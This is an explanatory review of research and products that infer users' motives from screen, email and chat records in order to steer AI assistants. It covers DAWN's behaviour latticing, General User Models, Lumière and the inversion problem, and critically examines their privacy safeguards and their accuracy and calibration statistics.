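# Inferring Users' Underlying Needs to Steer AI Agents: How It Works, Where It Fails and What the Evidence Shows

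## Acting on needs instead of instructions

Most AI assistants try to produce what a person asks for in a typed request. Some newer assistants also work from a description of the person. Software collects records of what someone does on a computer or phone, a language model infers from those records what the person wants and why, and the assistant uses the inferences to decide what to offer or do next. Researchers in human-computer interaction have worked on versions of this since the early 1990s, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Google offer assistants that draw on what users keep in their mail and other apps. This approach is meant to provide help that fits the person as well as the wording of the request, but the assistant may act on a wrong idea of what the person wants.

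In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the proposals of DAWN, an AI agent they built at Stanford University, with those of an agent that had information about the task but no inferences about the person. For a doctoral student's research presentation, the comparison agent offered to read her research documents and draft an outline, with suggested content for each part from the introduction to the conclusions. DAWN offered to read her materials and write out the questions her committee might ask, sorted by difficulty and topic, with a suggested approach to each answer.

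DAWN based its proposal on two inferences from the student's earlier computer use. She seemed to use AI partly to manage the pressure of gaps in her knowledge and partly in place of a mentor. She also seemed persistent and methodical in structured competitions, but tended to seek outside guidance when a social or bureaucratic situation was unclear. Facing a committee is plausibly such a situation, and an outline does little to prepare anyone for its questions.

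She gave neither agent an instruction. The software inferred from her screen that she was preparing a presentation, and both agents then made proposals. If she had typed "help me with my presentation", an assistant that followed instructions would probably have produced something like the outline.

An *instruction* is what the user asks for, and an assistant that merely follows it uses the request and the material that comes with it. The *task* is the work to be done, whether the user named it or the software guessed it. An *underlying need* is what the user wants or would benefit from beyond completing the task. In this case, if the inferences are right, the student needs to be ready for hard questions. A *user model* is a stored description of a person that the assistant uses when it acts and that can be updated. *Steering* means adding inferred needs to the agent's input so that they change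 which action it proposes or takes. The inferences about the student steered DAWN in this way when its language model received them along with the task.

The phrase "wants or would benefit from" combines two things that can differ. The student can confirm what she wants, but somebody, or some software, judges what would benefit her. Much of the disagreement over these systems starts with this difference, and developers have begun to write rules about how far an assistant may go beyond a request.

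### Details, preferences and motives

"Personalisation" covers operations that need different information and fail in different ways. Suppose the student had explicitly asked for slides.

The assistant might lack a detail that her calendar or email could supply, such as which presentation she meant or how long she had to speak. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), which describes Google's system for connecting its Gemini assistant to a user's data, gives a similar example. Someone asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, and the model searches their email for the booking. In both cases, the missing detail is a fact with a right answer. The assistant may find an old booking or the wrong one, but the user can usually see the mistake in the reply and correct it in a sentence.

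Remembering a preference means using information from earlier occasions. If the student once said that she likes very few words on a slide, the assistant can store that and apply it without another reminder. ChatGPT's memory works roughly this way. Gangwar (2026) reported in June, in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, that OpenAI has revised it so that stored memories change over time and stay relevant. The added risk is that the assistant applies a preference that is out of date or belongs to a different setting, a fault Google acknowledges in its own product.

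Inferring a motive is a bigger step, because no file contains the answer. A person or model has to connect many pieces of behaviour and explain them. For example, one participant in the Stanford research used a website timer in his work sessions, which could be observed directly. DAWN's method inferred that his productivity tools signalled an intention to work but didn't always direct what he did, and that he often used them only after tasks had piled up. He can confirm at a glance that he used the timer, but to check the inference he has to think about his own behaviour, and he may not be sure.

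Inferring a motive requires days of records from unrelated applications, which is far more intrusive than looking up a hotel. Its errors are also worse, because a wrong motive can fit all the evidence. A student who consults an AI before meeting her committee may be nervous or just short of time, and the screenshots could look much the same. The user can see a wrong hotel in the answer, but a wrong motive leads to an odd suggestion, and the user can't tell where it came from unless the assistant shows its reasoning. The mistake can then affect every later task in which the assistant uses the inferred motive.

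### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) illustrates the main argument for taking this risk with a fictional "smart" pantry. The pantry tracks what its owner eats and reorders to match, so the milk never runs out. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, and had kept it in check by buying only a few small bags. Because the pantry's records show that the owner eats whatever Doritos are in the house, it gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more and more of those. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

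Kleinberg et al. stipulate that the pantry's manufacturer aims only to make an appliance that customers will enjoy in the long term. The pantry's predictions are also accurate. But it treats what people eat as what they want, so it reproduces a habit that its owner was trying to control.

The paper calls this an inversion problem. The designer's real goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that the behavioural data do not record, so the designer has to work backwards from the behaviour to the state behind it. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires knowing how temperature, pressure and salinity change the speed of sound in water. Inferring wishes from behaviour would similarly require a psychological model of how wishes turn into actions. Without one, more data will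 improve the prediction of behaviour but won't make the wish any clearer.

Their best evidence from a real product is an audit of Facebook that two of the four carried out with other researchers. Facebook's Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In the United States it ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. Yet the same users valued both groups' posts about equally when asked how much they would like to see particular posts. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends, a choice people make more deliberately, did not show the pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The most likely explanation is that Feed learned from quick, half-automatic reactions and reproduced a bias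 that users did not endorse when they stopped to think.

The worry also applies to assistants. Zhao and colleagues describe a user who has ChatGPT complete her homework even though she needs to gain expertise in the subject. An assistant that has learned her habits well will offer to do the next assignment.

None of this shows that any particular method can recover what people want, but Kleinberg et al. offer some partial remedies. A designer can compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end, for example, and a wide gap between the two measures shows where behaviour is a poor guide. A company can also question a small sample of users and extend the answers to similar people. If 50-year-olds regret the Doritos and 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, the pantry can apply that to others like them. Even imperfect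 inversion helps, because a pantry that allows for several possible motives for eating the Doritos does better than one that assumes a single motive. But Kleinberg et al. also write that the formal psychological models the job requires are mostly lacking, and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. DAWN relies on a language model's general knowledge of people instead of the tested psychological model they wanted. The inversion argument cannot settle whether that is good enough, so it has to be tested in experiments.

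A seemingly easier alternative is to ask users what they need. Zhao and colleagues object that explaining one's motives for every interaction is a lot of work, and that people often struggle to articulate their needs even when asked. The objection is fair, but it can be taken too far. Researchers in the Facebook audit found the gap between behaviour and preference by asking people about specific posts. Judging a concrete example is probably easier than describing one's motives from scratch, so systems could infer needs first and then check with the user.

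Ludwig and Mullainathan, who co-wrote the inversion paper, have since moved in that direction. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), they and their colleagues describe a dilemma in behavioural economics. Leaving people alone respects their choices but does little about their mistakes, while nudging them addresses mistakes but requires assumptions about what is good for everybody. The paper suggests that algorithms could act as "thought partners" that help people get closer to reflective equilibrium, roughly the judgements a person would still hold after thinking them through.

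### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft Research began its Lumière project in 1993 to infer what users of office software were trying to do and when they would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), which dates from 1998 but went online later, defines a need as information or an automated action that reduces the time or effort of reaching a goal. This definition is much narrower than the current sense, because under it, software that finished a student's homework for her would fully meet her need.

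The team started by having human experts stand in for the software. Volunteers worked through tasks in Excel while the experts watched their screens from another room and typed advice, which the volunteers believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could identify the volunteers' goals this way, but were typically unsure of them. Wrong advice misled the volunteers, who took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and continued with the same line of advice. With practice, they grew more cautious and phrased advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

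The Excel prototype made these guesses with a Bayesian network, which links possible causes to observable signs by probabilities. A pause, for example, is weak evidence that the user needs help, because an unrelated interruption could also cause it. A pause after a search through several menus is stronger evidence. The experts gave some signs a half-life, measured in the number of actions since the event, so that older signs counted for less. The prototype then computed a probability for each of about 40 problems the user might be having, and a separate probability that the user wanted help right now. When the probability of wanting help passed a threshold that the user could adjust, a small window offered assistance. If the user ignored it, the window closed after a brief apology.

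Microsoft shipped a descendant of the Lumière prototype in January 1997 as the Office Assistant in Office 97, with a cartoon character to deliver the results. The product covered far more ground, up to thousands of goals in each application. Unlike the prototype, it kept no lasting profile of the user, did not reason about the user's competence, and considered only the most recent few actions. It also dropped the inference about when to offer help, so its conclusions appeared only when the user asked. The Office Assistant was therefore a weak test of Lumière's central idea, regardless of what people thought of the product.

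Lumière's engineers needed a specially modified version of Excel to see what users were doing, and they avoided modelling in any detail what documents were about. A present-day system can take screenshots across every application at once and have a language model read them, which removes much of the engineering difficulty. But the experts in the other room found that people watching a screen are often unsure what its user wants, and that users follow bad advice, and the newer approach solves neither problem.

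### What current products claim to infer

In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and can suggest or complete the next steps in a project (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) presented the product as a rival to Meta's Muse. OpenAI began with its more expensive plans and extended access to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan on December 2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people used them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

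OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced that extension, makes the company's boldest claims about inference. It says dots "learn what matters to you" and "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

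Google's nearest equivalent is Personal Intelligence, which it launched as a test version in the United States in January 2026. Woodward wrote in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that the best assistants "know you". The system connects Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search if the user turns those connections on. On its product page, *Personal Intelligence*, Google promises answers tailored to the user's "specific interests and needs" and excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria from the test. Google has since been adding sources. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that Google connected Wallet to the AI Mode of its search engine in November, with Drive and the Gemini app due within weeks.

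Other Google features tend more towards acting for the user. Gemini Intelligence, which reached the Pixel 11 phones in August, is supposed to follow what the user is doing and step in where it can save work, for example by bringing up flight details during a text conversation (Sood, 2026, *The Pixel 11 series is getting its own taste of Gemini Intelligence*). *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) reports that Tasks in Gemini, which carries out jobs for the user, became free in six countries in November.

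Venkatachary writes that Google tries to keep its model from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though the model will discuss them if the user asks. Venkatachary also writes that Google trains on prompts and on the inferences Gemini uses to answer them.

Several of these products are *proactive assistants*, which offer or take actions without a request. An assistant can do this using ordinary information, without any insight into the particular user. The television refund requires only a receipt, a current price and the safe assumption that almost anyone would like $300 back, whereas DAWN's list of committee questions depended on a theory about one particular student.

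## Building a model of what a user does

An assistant that reasons about motives first needs a record of what the user has been doing that a language model can search. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for building one. Unlike Lumière, which Horvitz also worked on, the method accepts anything a language model can read, from any application. DAWN's developers later compared DAWN with this method.

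A General User Model, or GUM, is a collection of *propositions*, which are plain-language statements about the user, each with a confidence score. While the first author was drafting the GUM paper, their own GUM gave a confidence of 0.8 to the proposition that they were writing the section on General User Models, 0.7 to the proposition that they were dealing with comments from their advisor, and 0.5 to the proposition that they were struggling with the technical evaluation. The scores are lower for statements that the screen shows less directly.

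An *observation* is a factual record, such as a screenshot or a description of it. A *proposition* is an inference from observations and can be wrong. A proposition may rest on many observations, each of which may also support other propositions.

### From a screenshot to a stored statement

Small programs called observers collect the data. The screen observer takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A model that can read images then transcribes what is on the screen and describes what the user did across up to ten screenshots. Another observer collects notifications. The first author also exported gym records and step counts as plain text and fed them to GUM without further preparation. GUM inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that the author was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise.

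Each observation then goes through a privacy check called the audit. The team based it on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its social setting. The language model receives the observation along with any stored propositions that bear on it, and answers five questions:

- Is the user disclosing anything new?
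- What type of data is it?
- Whom is it about?
- Who would receive it?
- Should the data go to the model at all?

In the paper's example, a computer science professor types a banking password. His GUM already contains propositions that he is careful with login details and discusses money only with his spouse, so the answer to the last question is no and the audit blocks the observation. The audit would allow a work email about a conference.

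The next step turns observations into propositions. Suppose the screenshots show someone switching between YouTube and Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. The language model first writes that the user appears distracted and is moving between an ice-cream recipe video and occasional typing. It then uses this reasoning and the observation to generate the proposition "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." Writing the reasoning first tends to improve the result and leaves an explanation that the user can read later.

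The model also generates a confidence score from 1 to 10, which GUM converts to a fraction. GUM prompts the model for this score instead of using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, because those probabilities tend to be overconfident. The prompt instructs the model to be cautious, since an application may be on the screen without the user paying attention to it. The ice-cream proposition starts with a score of 6.

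Later, GUM produces a related proposition, that the user messaged ice-cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also with a score of 6. It searches its store for similar propositions and finds the earlier one. The language model labels each search result as identical, similar or unrelated. "User might have a sweet tooth" would count as similar, and a proposition that the user is a doctoral student in computer science would count as unrelated. Depending on the labels, GUM skips the new proposition, adds it, or revises what it has stored.

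To revise a proposition, the model receives the old and new propositions with their observations, reasoning and scores, and writes a replacement. In this example, the replacement is "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

The language model generates the new score of ten, as it did the two sixes, rather than calculating it with a formula. The revised statement also goes further than either original, since "regularly distracted" is a stronger claim than having looked at recipes and sent some to a colleague. A stronger claim would normally deserve less confidence on the same evidence. The example is probably best read as an illustration of the steps, because an appendix to the paper already gives the first version of the proposition a score of 10, so the score could not have risen.

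Revision can also lower confidence when new evidence contradicts an old proposition. If the score falls to zero, GUM keeps the proposition for the user to inspect but by default leaves it out of search results. According to General User Models' *Models API Reference*, each entry contains the proposition's text, reasoning and scores, a version number, a label that connects successive revisions, and links to the observations behind the proposition. Anyone who gets into the database can therefore read the evidence as well as the conclusions.

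### Retrieval and the decay factor

Each new observation can set off hundreds of searches, so GUM starts with a fast, standard method called BM25. It scores a stored text by the words it shares with the query, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for length. GUM then reduces the score according to the proposition's age:

adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−decay × *k* × age in days), where *k* = 2

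The language model also gives each proposition a decay score from 1 to 10. The paper elsewhere treats decay as a fraction, so a score of 4 becomes 0.4 here.

The first ice-cream proposition has a decay score of 4. After one day, its multiplier is exp(−0.4 × 2 × 1), or about 0.45, so a relevance of 5 falls to about 2.2. After three days, the multiplier is 0.09 and the relevance is below 0.5. The revised proposition has a decay score of 1, so its multiplier is still 0.55 after three days. It makes sense for a regular habit to stay relevant longer than something the user was seen doing once.

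But the paper's explanation of the decay factor runs the other way. It says that being a doctoral student "decays slowly" and gives that a factor of 1.0, while debugging a memory leak is a passing matter with a factor of 0.6. The formula produces the opposite result:

| Proposition | Decay factor | Multiplier after 1 day | Multiplier after 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author is a Ph.D. student | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
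| The author is debugging a memory leak | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |

After five days, the debugging job's multiplier is about 55 times as large as the doctorate's. The explanation and the paper's prompt for scoring an assistant's suggestions both use high numbers for things that last, while the formula and the ice-cream example do the opposite. Anyone who builds a GUM from the paper has to choose one convention. One fix is to replace the decay factor in the formula with one minus the factor, so that the doctorate never fades and the debugging job's multiplier drops to 0.02 after five days.

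Even if low scores mean slow decay, the formula reduces relevance quickly. A proposition with the lowest score, 0.1 as a fraction, keeps only 0.25% of its relevance after 30 days unless newer evidence refreshes it. The team did not test retrieval with and without the decay, so the published results don't show whether it affected the system's performance.

The last part of retrieval prevents GUM from returning the same statement several times in different words. GUM picks propositions one at a time, scoring each candidate as half its adjusted relevance minus half its similarity to the closest proposition already picked. A near-duplicate with a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 would score −0.05. A proposition with a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1 would score 0.2, so GUM would pick it first.

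### Accuracy and calibration

Shaikh and colleagues first tested GUM on email. Eighteen people, most of them recruited from an academic institution, each exported 200 recent messages from their main Gmail inbox. GUM and two reduced versions of it processed the messages in order. One reduced version could revise propositions but couldn't search past ones, so it worked only with as many as fit into the model's input. The other wrote propositions from each email without confidence scores or any memory of earlier ones. Participants marked ten propositions from each version as true or false and ranked the versions' output.

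| Version | Judged accurate | Brier score (lower is better) | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GUM | 76.15% | 0.17 | 62% |
| Without retrieval | 73.28% | 0.36 | 46% |
| Without retrieval or revision | 74.41% | none | 42% |

The differences in accuracy are well within the margin of error, so retrieval and revision did not detectably improve it. A language model can apparently infer true things about people from their email without much help. The team points out that accuracy alone is easy to achieve, since "the user is using their computer" would always count as correct. People did rank the full system's propositions higher, and its confidence scores were much better.

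*Calibration* is how well stated confidence matches the share of statements that turn out to be true. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements it makes with a confidence of 0.7 are true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each statement and its outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

For example, GUM inferred from emails about airline miles and credit card rewards that one participant was probably a frequent traveller. If it had given that statement a confidence of 0.9, the statement would score (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if true and 0.81 if false. A true statement with a confidence of 0.3 would score 0.49. A perfect score is zero, and a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

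By that standard, GUM's 0.17 is respectable, while the version without retrieval would have scored better by giving every proposition 0.5. But a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76, the share that turned out to be true, would score about 0.18, almost the same as GUM, so the Brier score alone is weaker evidence of good calibration than it first appears. This comparison is a little unfair to GUM, because nobody knows the right share in advance and because the team deliberately sampled propositions from across the range of confidence. GUM's individual scores also carried some information, since participants judged every proposition with a confidence of 10 to be true.

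Most of the error came from confidence scores that were too low. Shaikh and colleagues prefer this to overconfidence, because an assistant that wrongly treats a preference as known can lose the user's trust. But an application may ignore a true and useful proposition if its score is low.

The second test used screenshots. Five people ran Gumbo, an assistant built on GUM, on their own computers for five days, and for the first 24 hours it only collected data. They judged 79% of the sampled propositions accurate, which is close to the email result. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every proposition a probability of 0.5 or the roughly 0.17 from giving every one 0.79. The paper nevertheless describes the result as a replication of good calibration. The errors again came from underconfidence, so an application that treated GUM's scores as probabilities would have given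 too little weight to many true propositions. The sample was also small because the university's ethics board had capped it at five, and all the participants knew the authors directly or through a mutual acquaintance.

Some of the mistakes had recognisable causes. When working from email, some GUMs focused too much on one part of a person's life, such as a hobby or a recent purchase, and one treated the contents of a phishing email as the user's own interest. GUM occasionally invented applications that weren't on the user's computer or connected two unrelated propositions. It also had no information about what people did away from the screen.

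*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found the same weak link between a system's design and its rated accuracy. It tested Tempo, a system that infers long-term goals from a week of screenshots. The 14 participants rated 80% of Tempo's inferred goals as accurate, and 79% for each of two versions with major parts removed. Removing those parts did affect other ratings, such as whether the goals matched people's priorities. So a high accuracy rating does not establish that a user model has captured anything important. When Zhao and colleagues had people rate GUM's statements from −3 to 3, the average was 1.72 for accuracy but −0.37 for depth, or how far a statement explains behaviour instead of just describing it.

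Another way to test a user model is to compare its predictions with what the user does next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, using a month of phone records from 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time. They trained a model to predict each person's next actions, and a second language model scored the predictions from 0 to 1 by their similarity to what happened. Of the predicted sequences, 17.1% scored at least 0.5, as did 26% of the most confident ones. That is a fair result when a person could do thousands of things next. The method also doesn't require users to rate statements about themselves. But it trains the model to predict behaviour correctly, which the smart pantry in the inversion argument also did.

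### What the record exposes

The email study also tested the audit. Participants skipped any proposition that violated their privacy preferences, which came to 7 of the 180 from the full system. None of the propositions contained a card number, phone number or address word for word. One participant, who flagged two propositions, was surprised that GUM had named some of their friends. Those friends had sent ordinary messages and presumably didn't know software would draw inferences from them.

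Seven in 180 is about 4%. Each person saw only ten propositions from the full system, and a GUM that runs for months would hold far more. At the same rate, a thousand propositions would include nearly 40 that the user did not want included.

Another weakness in the audit's design is that it infers what people are willing to share from what they have shared before. In the screen study, one participant had read about sensitive topics and discussed them with others, and the audit treated this as permission to store inferences about them. The participant objected that the standard for storage should be stricter than their behaviour implied, and wanted to be able to inspect the audit itself. The inversion problem applies here too, because discussing something with a friend is poor evidence of wanting a computer to keep a record of it.

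Tempo adds a simpler safeguard before its own GUM-style audit. A program on the user's computer searches each screenshot for patterns such as credit card numbers and health record identifiers, and deletes any image that contains one. This check doesn't depend on inferring what the user would want. Users can also exclude particular applications and websites or pause the recording. Pattern matching cannot catch a sensitive inference from harmless-looking material, so the audit is still needed.

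GUM's privacy protection depends heavily on how someone installs it. According to General User Models' *Core API Reference*, the audit is off by default. The paper says that all data stays on the user's device, but in the study the language models ran on servers that the researchers controlled, and only the finished propositions and related data were saved locally. The General User Models setup guide also includes options for running the models on cloud machines or connecting with an OpenAI key. With either option, the database stays on the user's computer, but the material used to make the inferences is sent elsewhere.

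Even accurate, private statements about users can be unpleasant for them to read. GUM inferred from one participant's delivery emails that they valued convenience and were willing to pay for it. A participant in the same study wrote that a proposition was not wrong, but "it feels kind of weird seeing this in writing". In the screen study, one person found it judgemental when GUM recorded that they were struggling to fix bugs, while another felt validated by a proposition that unread emails were causing them stress. A third wanted to hide statements about their abilities, even true ones, and see only the assistant's suggestions.

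Hiding them would make the assistant more comfortable to use, but the user would lose the chance to correct a mistake before the assistant acted on it. Some people also became less uncomfortable over time, even though the record was just as sensitive. Two of the five participants sometimes forgot that the software was running. Two wanted to keep using it after the study and thought about ways to give it more data. But one said that without knowing and trusting the researcher, "I would never install this thing", and a company offering such a product would have to earn that trust from strangers.

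Keeping the record secret does not fully protect it either, because an assistant's behaviour can reveal what the record contains. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that deal with other people or companies on a user's behalf. It found that an outsider could infer parts of the user's hidden profile from the agent's choices, using ordinary requests and no access to the stored data. For example, if an agent keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, the other party can guess that the user is vegetarian. The finding held for research systems and commercial memory services. The study did not test GUM, and an assistant that shows suggestions only to its owner reveals much less to outsiders, but the risk grows when the assistant starts booking, buying and negotiating.

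Replacing the original records with a summary does not remove this risk, because the summary is only useful if it influences the agent's choices. Li and colleagues also tested defences. Checking each reply separately left much of the profile open to inference, because several replies together can reveal what no single reply does. A stricter defence compared the agent's choice with the one it would have made without personalisation, and withheld choices that differed too much. This reduced the leakage but made the agent worse at tasks that called for personalisation. No setting they tried stopped the leakage while matching the performance of an undefended agent, because the choices that fit the user best are often the ones that reveal the user's profile.

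## Inferring the motives behind behaviour

GUM inferred from one participant's screen recordings that she was applying for doctoral programmes. Behaviour latticing, Zhao and colleagues' method, inferred from the same recordings that she acted confidently when helping others but avoided decisions about her own career. The second statement is an *insight*, an inference about the motive behind behaviour.

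The paper's two criteria for an insight are accuracy and explanatory *depth*, which GUM's statements mostly lacked. "Amy uses Overleaf to write her paper" is accurate but has no depth. "Amy prefers Overleaf because it reinforces her identity as a 'serious' academic" has depth, but it would be false if Amy used Overleaf only because her co-authors did. Depth makes accuracy harder to achieve, because a statement that explains more can be wrong in more ways.

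### Building the lattice

The method accepts any long record of behaviour, such as chat logs or screenshots. Software divides the record into sessions. A session is one conversation in a chat log or one calendar day of computer use. A language model then writes observations about each session, and these form the bottom layer of the lattice.

Next, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering, reads all the observations from a session together. It looks for groups of observations that recur, contradict each other or are in tension. For each group, it writes an insight with a title, a short description and a list of the supporting observations. The model then repeats this step using the insights from all the sessions as input.

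In the paper's notation, a lattice with *n* layers consists of L₀, L₁ and so on up to Lₙ₋₁. L₀ contains the observations, and every higher layer contains insights. The *k*th insight in layer *j* is ℓ(*j*, *k*), and its evidence is the set S(*j*, *k*), which the model selects from the layer immediately below:

S(*j*, *k*) ⊆ Lⱼ₋₁

Each insight links to every item in its evidence set, so a reader can trace any insight back to the original observations. DAWN uses three layers: L₀ for observations, L₁ for insights within a day and L₂, the output, for insights across days. Zhao and colleagues stopped at three because too many layers could make the insights overly abstract.

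The links are many-to-many, so one observation can support several insights. The same act can mean different things depending on what else is observed. Suppose someone spends a morning on administrative tasks. This suggests a habit of taking on too much if they also offered to do extra work for the lab, but "productive procrastination" if they also have a list of unfinished, more important tasks. A method that put each observation in only one group would have to discard one of these readings, whereas the lattice can keep both. The model determines how many insights each observation supports. Some observations are linked to almost every insight, and others to none.

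This flexibility means that if the model misreads an observation that supports many insights, they can all be wrong together, even though they seem to confirm one another. An insight's evidence set also has no place for observations that count against it.

### From Amy's chat log to an insight

In the paper's worked example, a researcher called Amy is writing a paper with ChatGPT's help. She asks for an honest opinion on whether her discussion section captures enough nuance. ChatGPT responds with a new draft. Amy tells it to stick to refining what she has, because the new draft is "too pretentious".

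In one of the resulting observations, Amy requested a more theoretically grounded rewrite, suited to a particular academic conference, then changed her mind. In another, she repeatedly adjusts ChatGPT's text to match her own tone. The model groups these with other observations and infers that Amy wants AI to speed up her writing, but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice.

That L₁ insight comes from one conversation, so it might apply only to this paper. The model therefore compares it with insights from Amy's other conversations, where the same pattern might appear when she studies new material or prepares a presentation. The final insight is that Amy balances wanting to show theoretical sophistication with worrying about seeming inaccessible. It is labelled with the context where it applies, "presenting academic work", and linked to all the insights and observations beneath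 it.

Each step moves further from what the log shows. Amy's repeated edits are fairly good evidence that she wants to keep her own voice. The final insight adds that she worries about how other people see her, but the part of the conversation printed in the paper offers little support for that beyond the word "pretentious". She may dislike pretentious prose, or know that her co-author does.

The current method would not catch such a mistake, because it only builds upwards from observations to insights. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a downward pass, in which the model would use its insights to re-examine how it had grouped the observations, or even which observations it had made. *Mind Modeling* (2026) instead proposes that a system keep several explanations of the same behaviour and revise them as evidence arrives. For Amy, it would store both "dislikes inflated prose" and "worries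 about seeming inaccessible" until her later behaviour favoured one of them. A lattice can attach one observation to two insights, but it does not mark those insights as rival explanations.

### Grouping by tension instead of topic

Many user-modelling systems group observations by similarity, recency or importance. To show how grouping methods differ, Zhao and colleagues applied three of them to the same observations about Amy. One was HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, which grouped numerical representations of each observation's meaning. Another was LLooM, which used a language model to group observations by shared concepts.

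| Method | Example group | Observations in the group |
|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | Fleet Week | Amy checks the programme and news of a naval festival; she discusses going with a friend |
| LLooM | Academic coordination | She proposes a meeting time by email; she chases a reply about conference flight costs |
| Behaviour latticing | Reliance on AI, while studying AI overreliance | She asks ChatGPT whether her results make sense; she writes about overreliance on AI; she asks Gemini to turn her notes into prose |

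The first two groups could serve as folder names. The third connects what Amy studies with how she works. A search for similar wording probably would not have grouped her request to Gemini with her notes on overreliance.

But the example also shows how easily a model can find a tension. People who study overreliance on AI can still use AI sensibly, and asking it to check some figures is not necessarily overreliance. The other lattice group, "Managing Infrastructural Challenges", contains a request to add money to a research account, a check of software permissions and a message asking for access to a project. LLooM could plausibly have produced this group too. The paper prints only two groups for each method, so the comparison illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

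One participant in the later test of DAWN checked Instagram likes, competitive programming rankings and other people's salaries. The model connected these habits and inferred that he often judged himself by external measures. He already knew about each habit but said he would not have connected them. Sorting by topic would probably have separated the habits into social media, programming and careers.

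### Depth and accuracy ratings

The main test of the insights involved eight graduate students in computer science and one research assistant, all of whom used language models several times a day. They recorded their screens for at least four days. Each then rated equal numbers of insights and GUM statements about themselves, which the researchers presented in two separate blocks in varying order.

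Participants rated their agreement with two sentences on a scale from −3 to +3. One measured accuracy ("This statement about me is accurate") and the other measured depth ("This statement reveals something important about who I am ..."). The researchers analysed the 174 ratings with three statistical tests.

| | Insights | GUM statements | Difference | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon test | Mixed model |
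|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1.17 | −0.37 | +1.54 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 1.30 | 1.72 | −0.42 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.09 |

The difference in depth is large, and every test supports it. Participants gave 75.9% of the insights a depth rating of at least 1.

The paper also concludes that the insights provide this depth "without sacrificing accuracy", but the evidence for that is much weaker. The p-value of 0.08 means that if the two kinds of statement were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would appear in about 8% of such studies. Researchers conventionally call a result significant below 5%, so this one narrowly misses. The Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of their average, gives a p-value below 5%. The mixed model gives 0.09, and it probably suits the design best because it accounts for each person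 giving many ratings.

Whichever test is used, a non-significant result means only that the study did not clearly detect a loss of accuracy, not that there was none. If the 174 ratings form 87 pairs, the reported t-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.89 points less accurate to 0.05 points more accurate. The data are therefore consistent with almost no loss, but also with a loss of nearly one point, where one point is the distance between "agree" and "somewhat agree".

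To show that accuracy was preserved, the researchers would have needed to choose the largest loss they could accept and show that the interval excluded it. This study would have failed that test with a limit of half a point. Zhao and colleagues had expected the insights to be less accurate, since interpreting behaviour carries a greater risk of error than reporting it, and the best estimate is that accuracy did fall.

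The insights still did fairly well, with a median accuracy rating of 2, or "agree". Sapkota and colleagues report an average accuracy of 1.25 on the same scale for Tempo's inferred goals, so a score of about 1.3 may be typical of this kind of inference. But some insights were plainly wrong. One participant rejected the claim that she browsed social media or booked personal appointments when she felt pressure at work. A student who was recorded during spring break found several insights untypical of her.

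The comparison with GUM also doesn't show where the depth came from, because behaviour latticing differs from GUM in both its structure and its explicit instructions to infer motives. A fairer test of the structure would give a model the same observations and instructions without the layers.

Sapkota and colleagues ran something close to that test on Tempo, which has a four-level hierarchy. They compared two versions that lacked the participants' descriptions of themselves, one with the hierarchy and one that inferred goals directly from the observations. The hierarchy raised the ratings of individual goals by 0.05 points, which was not significant, but it raised the ratings of each person's goals as a set by 0.72 points. When participants judged whether the set reflected what mattered to them and not just what they did, the version with the hierarchy averaged 0.79 and the version without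 it 0.07. Tempo's hierarchy differs from a behaviour lattice, but the result suggests that layers help a model choose a representative set of statements more than they improve individual statements.

### The Barnum effect

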